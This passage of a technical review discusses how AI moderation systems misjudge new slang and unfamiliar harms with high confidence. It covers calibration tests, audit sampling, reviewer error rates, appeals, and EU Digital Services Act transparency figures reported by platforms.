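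A clearer rule can do more than either, because it applies to every later post of the same kind. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, three people decided whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models' agreement with the people reached between 0.54 and 0.64, although Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

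A rule could state whether a metaphorical call for violence against a company, like the tweet about Fox News, counts as a violation. Raters who had been guessing at the policy would then agree, and so would a capable model. Bachar and colleagues use a separate code for policy gaps, which is one way to collect such cases.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend showing people the texts on which several models disagree, revising the rule, and repeating this until clearer instructions no longer reduce the disagreement. They also warn against forcing the remaining cases into a category just to raise agreement, since a rule that everyone applies consistently can still measure the wrong thing. For example, moderators who remove every post containing a certain slur will agree perfectly, but they will also remove posts by people describing the abuse they received.

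## New slang and new kinds of harm

Posts that use new slang differ from disputed content because neither the model nor the reviewer may know what they mean. The policy may also have no rule against a new kind of harm. In both cases, the model can be highly confident in a wrong decision, and the post then never reaches a reviewer.

### How a model can be sure of a post it has misread

Suppose pupils at a school start using "park" to mean that a whole class stops speaking to someone until they leave. One of them writes, "We're parking Mia on Friday, bring everyone." The table shows this post under three versions of the prompt, with invented confidence figures.

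| What the prompt contains | How the model reads the post | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post and the current policy | A trip to the park | Do not flag | 98% |
| The same, plus the meaning of "park" | A plan to shun a classmate, which no rule forbids | Do not flag | 96% |
| The same, plus a new rule against organized exclusion | A plan to shun a classmate | Flag | 93% |

In the first row, the model interprets a word by its old meaning and misses the new one. Every word is common and the sentence makes sense under the old meaning, so nothing in the text lowers the model's confidence.

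The confidence score doesn't measure familiarity either, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of 2 for "flag" and 6 for "do not flag" give 98% confidence, and so do logits of −8 and −4. Recording the total probability of the two labels won't reveal that a model has misread a post, because the model still answers in the right format.

Even a model that detected an unknown word could reasonably be confident that a post is harmless. If 1% of posts are harmful and the text gives no evidence either way, the best estimate is a 99% chance that the post is harmless. That estimate is good for unfamiliar posts only if they are harmful no more often than other posts. If 30% of them were harmful, the model would report 99% confidence but be right on only 70% of them.

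In the second row, the model interprets the post correctly, and "do not flag" is the right answer under its policy, so the fault is in the policy. The decision would match reference labels made under the same policy, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem. This may partly explain ShieldGemma's misses on harms outside its four-part policy.

### What models know about recent language

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 onward. They compared how well four models, all now outdated versions, and three groups of people understood these expressions. The groups were 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

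| Group or model | Basic meaning | How meaning varies with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The young people did better partly because Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models against interpretations that Generation Alpha users had validated. The moderators' result matters more for routing, because they recognized possible harm about as rarely as the models did. Sending a post in new slang to an ordinary reviewer may therefore not correct the decision.

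The models' prompts contained only the expression, without a conversation around it. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery, and the surrounding messages often show which.

Larger tests use neologisms, which are new words or old words with new meanings. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on Korean neologisms and split the results at each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Given only the word, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 35% of words from before their cutoff and 11% of later ones. Given one example sentence as well, they correctly defined 31% of the later words. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 sol, one of the newest models tested, scored 58% on words from before its cutoff and 20% on later ones.

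Models are also worse at defining words that appeared shortly before their cutoff, probably because less text about those words existed by then. GPT-5.6 sol, which has a cutoff of February 2026, defined 69% of the words collected from the web that dated from 2020, but only 42% of those from 2025.

Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings, like "park" in the example, because such meanings are hard to date. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese neologisms, includes 850 such words. GPT-5.1 defined only 55% of them correctly. But when it was given four sentences containing the same word, three with the old meaning and one with the new, it picked out the one with the new meaning 96% of the time. A model could do this by finding the odd one out, without knowing what the new meaning was. A moderation model usually sees one post at a time, so it has no such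 comparison.

A model that doesn't know a term may also invent a plausible meaning. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives the example of an "angel shot", a code that tells a bartender a customer is not safe. A model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

### Hate speech classifiers over time

*HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers were much less accurate on text written long before or after their training data. The decline can be gradual or sudden. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes a drop of about 20% in the performance of classifiers of opinions about vaccines in early 2020, as news of Covid-19 spread.

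*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over the period. The score for mT0-large, a small open model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38.

However, hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, and that lowers F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. The scores of another model, FLAN-T5-small, show how much rarer. It never correctly flagged a post and apparently flagged none at all. If s is the share of harmless posts, a program that flags nothing has an F1 on harmless posts of

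F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

FLAN-T5-small scored 0.671 on the 2017 data and 0.828 on the 2022 data, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. Combining those shares with each model's two F1 scores gives its approximate error rates.

| Model | Hateful posts caught, 2017 | Hateful posts caught, 2022 | False alarms, 2017 | False alarms, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 31% | 36% |
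| mT0-large | 49% | 49% | 44% | 44% |

Most of the apparent decline therefore comes from the changing mix of posts. The estimates are rough, since the 2017 sample seems to have had only about 100 posts. All the posts predate GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles language it has never seen.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a neologism. GPT-4o changed its decision on 9.4% of them. The sentence pairs came from *NEO-BENCH*, and Zheng and colleagues note that the swapped words are not exact synonyms, so some of the changed decisions may have been correct.

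### Whether confidence falls too

These slang, neologism and Reddit tests measured accuracy but not confidence in a moderation decision, so they can't show whether the extra errors would reach reviewers. Kim and colleagues allowed models to answer "don't know" but counted that as wrong, so their accuracy scores don't distinguish those answers from wrong guesses.

Most evidence on model confidence comes from tasks other than content moderation. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models to state better-calibrated confidence on math problems. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions, but clear errors remained. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly corrected overconfidence on data unlike the training data, and high-confidence answers were still right less often than their confidence scores indicated.

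One remedy for shifted data is to estimate confidence from agreement between answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for such a method on math problems in languages outside the calibration data, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But lower calibration error doesn't guarantee that a method can rank decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, and Hu found that sampling agreement did this poorly in moderation.

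Unfamiliar content can also cause false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether citations are genuine and found that false positives rose for papers published after the training cutoff. The models seem to have relied on remembering a paper to confirm that it existed. A moderation model might similarly flag harmless new slang because it looks like coded language.

The closest evidence from moderation is the guard models' average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 51% on adversarial prompts. People wrote those prompts to fool a model, so ordinary slang may affect calibration differently.

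### A time-split test

An operator can measure the effect by comparing the model's results on labeled posts from before and after its training cutoff. The model, prompt, policy, temperature correction and threshold must be the same for both sets.

A model's published cutoff is only a rough guide for splitting posts into older and newer sets. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from models' answers to questions about dated events. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave a cutoff of January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024, while the test found breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. Models have little knowledge of the months just before their cutoff, so the older set should end at least a year before the cutoff. The newer set should start after the latest plausible cutoff.

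The same reviewers should label both sets, in mixed order and under one policy. Otherwise, a change in labeling could look like a change in the model. Some reviewers need to know the slang. The operator should also weight the posts so that harmful posts make up the same share of each set, which avoids the problem in the Reddit comparison.

The next table shows two invented outcomes for 1,000 newer posts. The model makes the same number of errors in both.

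| | Older posts | Newer posts, confidence falls | Newer posts, confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Decided automatically | 800 | 700 | 800 |
| Errors among those | 24 | 21 | 80 |
| Selective risk | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Sent to reviewers | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Reviews that find an error | 38% | 46% | 40% |

If confidence falls, the platform pays for 100 more reviews, but its automated decisions are as reliable as before. If confidence stays high, errors among automated decisions more than triple. An operator who watched only the review queue would miss this increase, because the number of reviews doesn't change and reviewers find errors at nearly the same rate as before.

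ECE should rise in the second case, since accuracy drops and confidence doesn't. AURC also depends on the error rate. If a score achieved 70% of the possible improvement over a random order in both sets, its AURC would still rise from 0.034 to 0.057 as the error rate rose from 10% to 16%. The operator should therefore compare the share of possible improvement achieved as well as the AURC.

Topics change along with vocabulary, so a difference in results between older and newer posts doesn't prove that slang caused it. The operator can rewrite some of the newer posts in plain language and run both versions through the model. If the model passes "We're parking Mia" but flags "From Friday, the whole class will stop talking to Mia", the slang is the problem. If it passes both with high confidence, the policy probably lacks a rule for this kind of harm.

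To test how the model handles new kinds of harm, the operator can remove one rule from the policy and run the model on posts that break only that rule. The main result is the share of these posts that the model passes with confidence above the threshold. Reviewers must label the posts under the full policy, or the misses will count as correct decisions.

A test on a withheld harm is easier than a truly new harm, because the model's training data probably covered the withheld one. A developer who trains a guard model can also leave the harm out of the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this with four randomly chosen topics and reports that the guard still generalized well to them.

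### Scores for unfamiliar input

One possible remedy is a separate score for how unusual a post is. A common choice is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

An operator could compute this with a small open model and escalate posts above a limit, whatever the moderation model's confidence.

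*NEO-BENCH* suggests that this would often pick the wrong posts. Zheng and colleagues inserted neologisms into passages and used nine small open models to rank each one by perplexity against 5,000 common words. The average neologism ranked 463rd, compared with 45th for an ordinary word that fitted the passage, so new words do generally raise perplexity. But old words with new meanings ranked 266 places closer to the low-perplexity end than other neologisms did, and models defined and translated them correctly least often. Entirely new words had the highest perplexity but were easier to define. "We're parking Mia" would probably score as ordinary, while a harmless post with a misspelling could go to a reviewer.

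Looking for new words across the whole platform may work better than scoring each post. Kim and colleagues built a program that extracted 3.9 million candidate expressions from Korean text and ranked them. Only 19% of the top 2,000 were neologisms. Language models then checked the evidence for each candidate, and 95.5% of a sample of the words they accepted were neologisms. The program looks for new forms, so it would miss an old word with a new meaning, such as "park". Zheng and colleagues found some of these words by looking for changes in how often people searched for them. A platform could look for similar changes in how often words appear in its posts and ask people to investigate.

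### An explicit "not covered" answer

An operator can extend Bachar and colleagues' code for policy gaps by adding a "not covered" answer for posts that seem harmful but break no listed rule. In the second row of the invented example, the model could then flag the plan to shun Mia instead of approving the post. Posts given this answer should go to a reviewer, because removing them automatically would in effect let the model write new rules. The new answer doesn't help in the first row, where the model interprets the post as being about a trip.

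Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested whether models notice when a policy has no category for a harm. They randomly removed half the harm categories from several policies and asked whether an unsafe item fitted any that remained. On two sets of text, Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 32% and 28%, and GPT-4o-mini had 36% and 34%. Both models tended to assign items to a remaining category even when none fitted. This is less dangerous for a platform than passing the item as safe, but it gives users the wrong reason for a removal and hides the gap in the policy.

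Yu and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter guard, trained on policies with missing categories, scored 64% and 68%. If half the items' categories were missing from the policies, a program that always answered "not covered" would score 67%, so these scores don't establish that the guard can separate covered from uncovered harms. Yu and colleagues also didn't test confidence.

### Looking up slang and adding rules

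The evidence for retrieval is stronger. Kim and colleagues asked three models to define words that appeared after the models' training cutoffs, giving them either an example sentence or web search. The table shows how often each model's definition was correct.

| Model | Words | Word alone | With one example | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
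| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

The samples are small, and a correct definition doesn't guarantee a correct moderation decision or a sensible confidence score. Search also helps only if somebody has explained the word online. A platform can partly avoid this problem by retrieving several recent posts that use the same expression, since examples helped two of the three models considerably.

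The program shouldn't leave the model to decide when to search, because a model that interprets "parking Mia" as a trip is unlikely to look it up. A more reliable design keeps a list of recent expressions and automatically adds the definition of any that appear to the prompt. Each definition should include the older meaning too, or the model may start flagging posts about cars.

When a new kind of harm appears, the platform has to write a rule for it, and the model has to apply that rule without having been trained on it. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model designed to accept new rules while it is running. *SafeVision* (2025) tested this ability on images, using written policies and four examples for eight new categories, including gambling and bullying. Its guard performed about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, while other specialized guards did much worse. An operator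 with an older guard may therefore need a general-purpose model to enforce a new rule until the guard can be retrained.

### Random review of confident decisions

Unfamiliarity scores, "not covered" answers and lookups all depend on detecting that a post is unusual, but random review does not. If reviewers check a random sample of the posts that the model passed with high confidence, "We're parking Mia" is as likely to be selected as any other post in that group.

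That chance is small. A harm found in one post in 10,000 would appear on average only once in every 10,000 reviews. The platform can raise the chance by sampling more heavily from posts containing expressions that have recently become much more common, and from communities where new slang tends to start. It should still sample some posts purely at random, because the next harmful expression may be one that nobody is watching for.

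Reviewers also have to understand what they are reading. The moderators in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study would have allowed many of the harmful expressions themselves. A platform could pay a panel of young users to explain new expressions, without showing them abusive posts, and give the explanations to both its reviewers and its model.

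## Checking the system once it is running

The errors that reach users come from both the model and the reviewers. If a system automates a share c of items with selective risk r, and reviewers get a share h of the escalated items wrong, then

total error = c × r + (1 − c) × h

At 80% coverage, Qwen2.5-32B's selective risk in Hu's test was 7.3%, meaning it was wrong on 7.3% of the items it decided itself. If the other 20% are escalated to reviewers who err on 15% of them, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 7.3% + 0.2 × 15% = 8.8%, compared with 13.6% when the model decides everything. The model was wrong on about 39% of the escalated items, so review helps only if reviewers err less often than that.

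Sending more items to reviewers can also raise the total error rate. At 50% coverage, selective risk falls to 4.4%, but with the same reviewers the total error rate rises to 9.7%. This is because the model was wrong on only about 12% of the extra items, while the reviewers are assumed to be wrong on 15%. Real reviewers would probably do better on these easier items, but an operator should measure that before expanding review.

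### How often reviewers are wrong

Platforms don't appear to publish their reviewers' error rates on escalated items, so the closest evidence comes from paid annotators. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who hadn't seen the workers' labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. Two workers gave the same label 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% of the time on clear-cut ones.

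If every worker has the same chance e of being wrong, and their errors are independent, two workers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 56% to 69% then implies an error rate of 33% to 19%. Reviewers with these error rates would reduce the total error in the example to between 10% and 12%, achieving at most half the improvement that perfect reviewers would. Reviewers with a 40% error rate, which single raters have on tweets that split people 3–2, would not reduce the total error.

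Written rules make reviewers more consistent, but they still disagree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judging Arabic posts reached a kappa of 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion. Annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached 0.50 on hate speech. The same paper cites a report that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each in an eight-hour shift.

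An operator can check its reviewers' decisions by giving some escalated items to a panel of experienced colleagues who don't see the first decision. The panel shouldn't see the model's decision either, because people may just accept it. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a tool in which reviewers check an AI system's findings about product video ads. When a reviewer accepted a finding, the tool copied its error category into the reviewer's record, and reviewers kept that category 91% of the time. This may be because the system was usually right, but labels collected this way can't establish that.

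### Auditing the automated decisions

Reviewers label only escalated items, so the model's confident mistakes don't appear in the review statistics. To measure selective risk, the operator has to send reviewers a random sample of the automated decisions as well. For an error rate p and a margin of d either way, with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring a 4.4% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,600 items, and halving that margin takes four times as many. A platform that wants the one-point margin for each of the EU's 24 official languages needs about 39,000 items in total.

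Auditors' mistakes can greatly inflate the measured error rate. If they mislabel 5% of items, a true error rate of 4.4% will be measured as 9.0% (0.044 × 0.95 + 0.956 × 0.05), and more than half of the apparent errors will be the auditors' own. Having a second person check each apparent error removes most of this bias, and only about one item in eleven needs the extra check.

Measuring rare harms requires far larger samples. If 4 in every 10,000 posts left up break a rule, a random sample of 1,600 will probably contain at most one violation. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 240,000 labels.

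Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The operator divides posts into groups by risk score, samples each group separately, and weights each group's violation rate by its share of all posts. Sampling is most efficient when each group's sample size is proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)), where W is the group's share of posts and p is its violation rate. If the riskiest 1% of posts contained three quarters of the violations in the example, the audit would need about 82,000 labels instead of 240,000. About 85% of those labels would still come from the other 99% of posts, where violations are harder to find.

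Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified sampling by classifier score on 1.7 million news-site comments. They built a simple keyword filter that was right on nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best sampling plans needed about half as many labels as random sampling to measure what the filter had missed. On six Reddit communities, stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. The scores came from a small classifier. A bad classifier increases the number of labels the audit needs but doesn't bias the result, because people supply the labels.

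The operator can use a different model to sort the posts into risk groups. The moderation model's own score would put the violations it most confidently missed in the lowest-risk group, but a second model might rank some of them much higher.

### What appeals and user reports can show

Appeals come from a small and unrepresentative group of users, but they still set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, give the formula

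wrongful removals / all removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

where D is the number of removals, R is the number reversed on appeal, and ε is the largest share of those reversals that could themselves be mistakes. In their example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals. If its target was at most 3% wrongful removals, it missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. When few people appeal, the minimum is lower than it could be, but it's still valid.

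The reversals must come from the same million removals, and appeal reviewers must use the same evidence and rules as the original decision. Otherwise, reversals due to a more lenient appeals policy or a bulk restoration after a software fault could look like moderation errors.

User reports set a minimum for the number of violating posts the system missed. If reports lead a platform to confirm 140,000 misses, and it has correctly removed at most 1,000,000 posts, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%.

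These checks can show that a system missed its target but not that it met it. A platform can lower R by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the model, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a policy in the same way. Appeals would then fail, and the audit would show high precision despite these errors.

### Warning signs

Audits take time, so an operator also needs metrics to check every day. Most changes in these metrics could have either a harmless or a worrying cause.

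| Change | Possible harmless cause | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More escalations | A news event brings more borderline posts | A prompt or model change lowered confidence | Rerun a fixed set of old posts |
| Fewer escalations | More easy posts, such as obvious spam | The model has become overconfident | Audit automated decisions |
| Higher mean confidence | Easier posts | The model is misreading new slang | Compare confidence with accuracy in the audit |
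| Reviewers reverse more decisions | The score is better at finding errors | The model is making more errors, or reviewers' standards have changed | Have reviewers relabel old items |
| Reviewers reverse fewer decisions | The model has improved | Reviewers are accepting its decisions unchecked | Hide the model's decision on a sample |
| More successful appeals | Appealing has become easier | More wrongful removals | Compare with the numbers of removals and appeals |
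| Fewer successful appeals | Fewer wrongful removals | Appeal reviewers have become stricter | Recheck rejected appeals |

If a system escalates 20% of 10,000 posts a day, the daily share will vary by about 0.8 points either way by chance alone. An operator who watches many languages and policies separately will also see many false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that 100 independent checks, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, have a 92% chance of producing at least one.

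A model update can invalidate both the fitted temperature and the threshold. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B needed a temperature of 5.9 and OLMo-2-7B needed 2.7. If an operator switched from OLMo to Qwen but kept the old temperature, a raw confidence of 0.99 would become 0.85 instead of 0.69. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would automate those decisions when it should send them to reviewers, who would notice only a shorter queue.

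The operator should refit the temperature as well as the threshold before using a new version of the model. Regularly rerunning a fixed set of labeled posts can reveal changes that a provider makes without notice. To compare two versions on live posts, the operator only needs to label a sample of the posts on which they disagree. When both versions make the same decision about whether to flag a post, they are both right or both wrong, so that post can't affect the difference in their error rates.

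### Training on reviewers' decisions

Training data drawn from reviewers' decisions covers only the posts the model was unsure about, so it leaves out the model's confident mistakes. In the Qwen example, the model was right on about 61% of escalated items and 86% of all items, so a correction fitted only to the reviewed items would assume too low an accuracy.

Active learning selects the items that a model should learn most from, often the ones it is least certain about. Hakimi and colleagues tested active learning with four small text classifiers. Each started with 30 labeled TikTok comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random selection. With human labels, for example, selecting the most uncertain comments gave an average F1 of 0.658 over the rounds, compared with 0.647 for random selection.

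This result may not apply to a platform's full stream of posts. A language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, and about a fifth of the rest were hostile, so a random sample contained plenty of useful examples. If only one post in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 530 will probably contain none.

Hakimi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels with classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels, and produced a better classifier in three of four cases. But the errors of classifiers trained on model labels were harder to catch by routing uncertain cases to human reviewers.

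| Source of training labels | Share of errors with confidence above 0.90 |
|---|---|
| People | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% to 30% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21% to 39% |

With a threshold of 0.90, none of these errors would reach a reviewer. A platform that trains a classifier on a language model's labels should therefore check the classifier's confident errors as well as its accuracy. Adding the randomly audited items to the training data would supply some of the missing examples, but the operator would need to keep a separate random sample for testing.

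### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires companies to publish, at least once a year, how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation systems. Most small companies are exempt. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break the accuracy figures down by official language.

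*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for these reports from July 2025. The largest platforms must report twice a year, within two months of the end of each period. The templates cover accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to measure them.

Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules also don't define what accuracy is measured against or require a platform to announce a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and then improve the figure by rejecting more appeals.

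Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain free of charge about a removal, or about a platform's decision to leave up something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may still remove a post automatically, because this rule applies only to decisions on complaints. The wording also doesn't explicitly require a person to read every complaint.

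Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People choose which decisions to contest, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

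### What platforms report

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the common templates. The table gives the platforms' own figures for their automated systems.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
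| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

YouTube's figures imply that about 1.1% of the items broke a rule and that the automated system caught almost none of them. A program that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. The accuracy of Facebook's systems rounds to 100% even though they missed 48% of violations.

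Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of decisions. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy must be at least 1 / (1/0.94 + 1/0.95 − 1), or about 0.90, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported. Snapchat may have measured the three on different samples or averaged them over countries.

TikTok's recall of 0.938 may leave out violations that nobody found, which recall would normally count as misses. Social Media Today reports that the company's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same period, so the two figures may be the same measurement. The reported accuracy fits this explanation, because together with the precision and recall it implies that harmless posts correctly left up made up at most about 3% of the items counted.

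TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the templates applied. The rate fell to 91.8% in the next report, probably because the measure changed rather than because the system suddenly got worse.

The figures for individual languages are even less complete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Readers therefore can't use most of these reports to check whether a system works worse in, say, Maltese than in English.

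Even a system with high precision makes many wrong removals when it removes millions of uploads. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). If precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region over the same period, down from 6,354 in October 2024.
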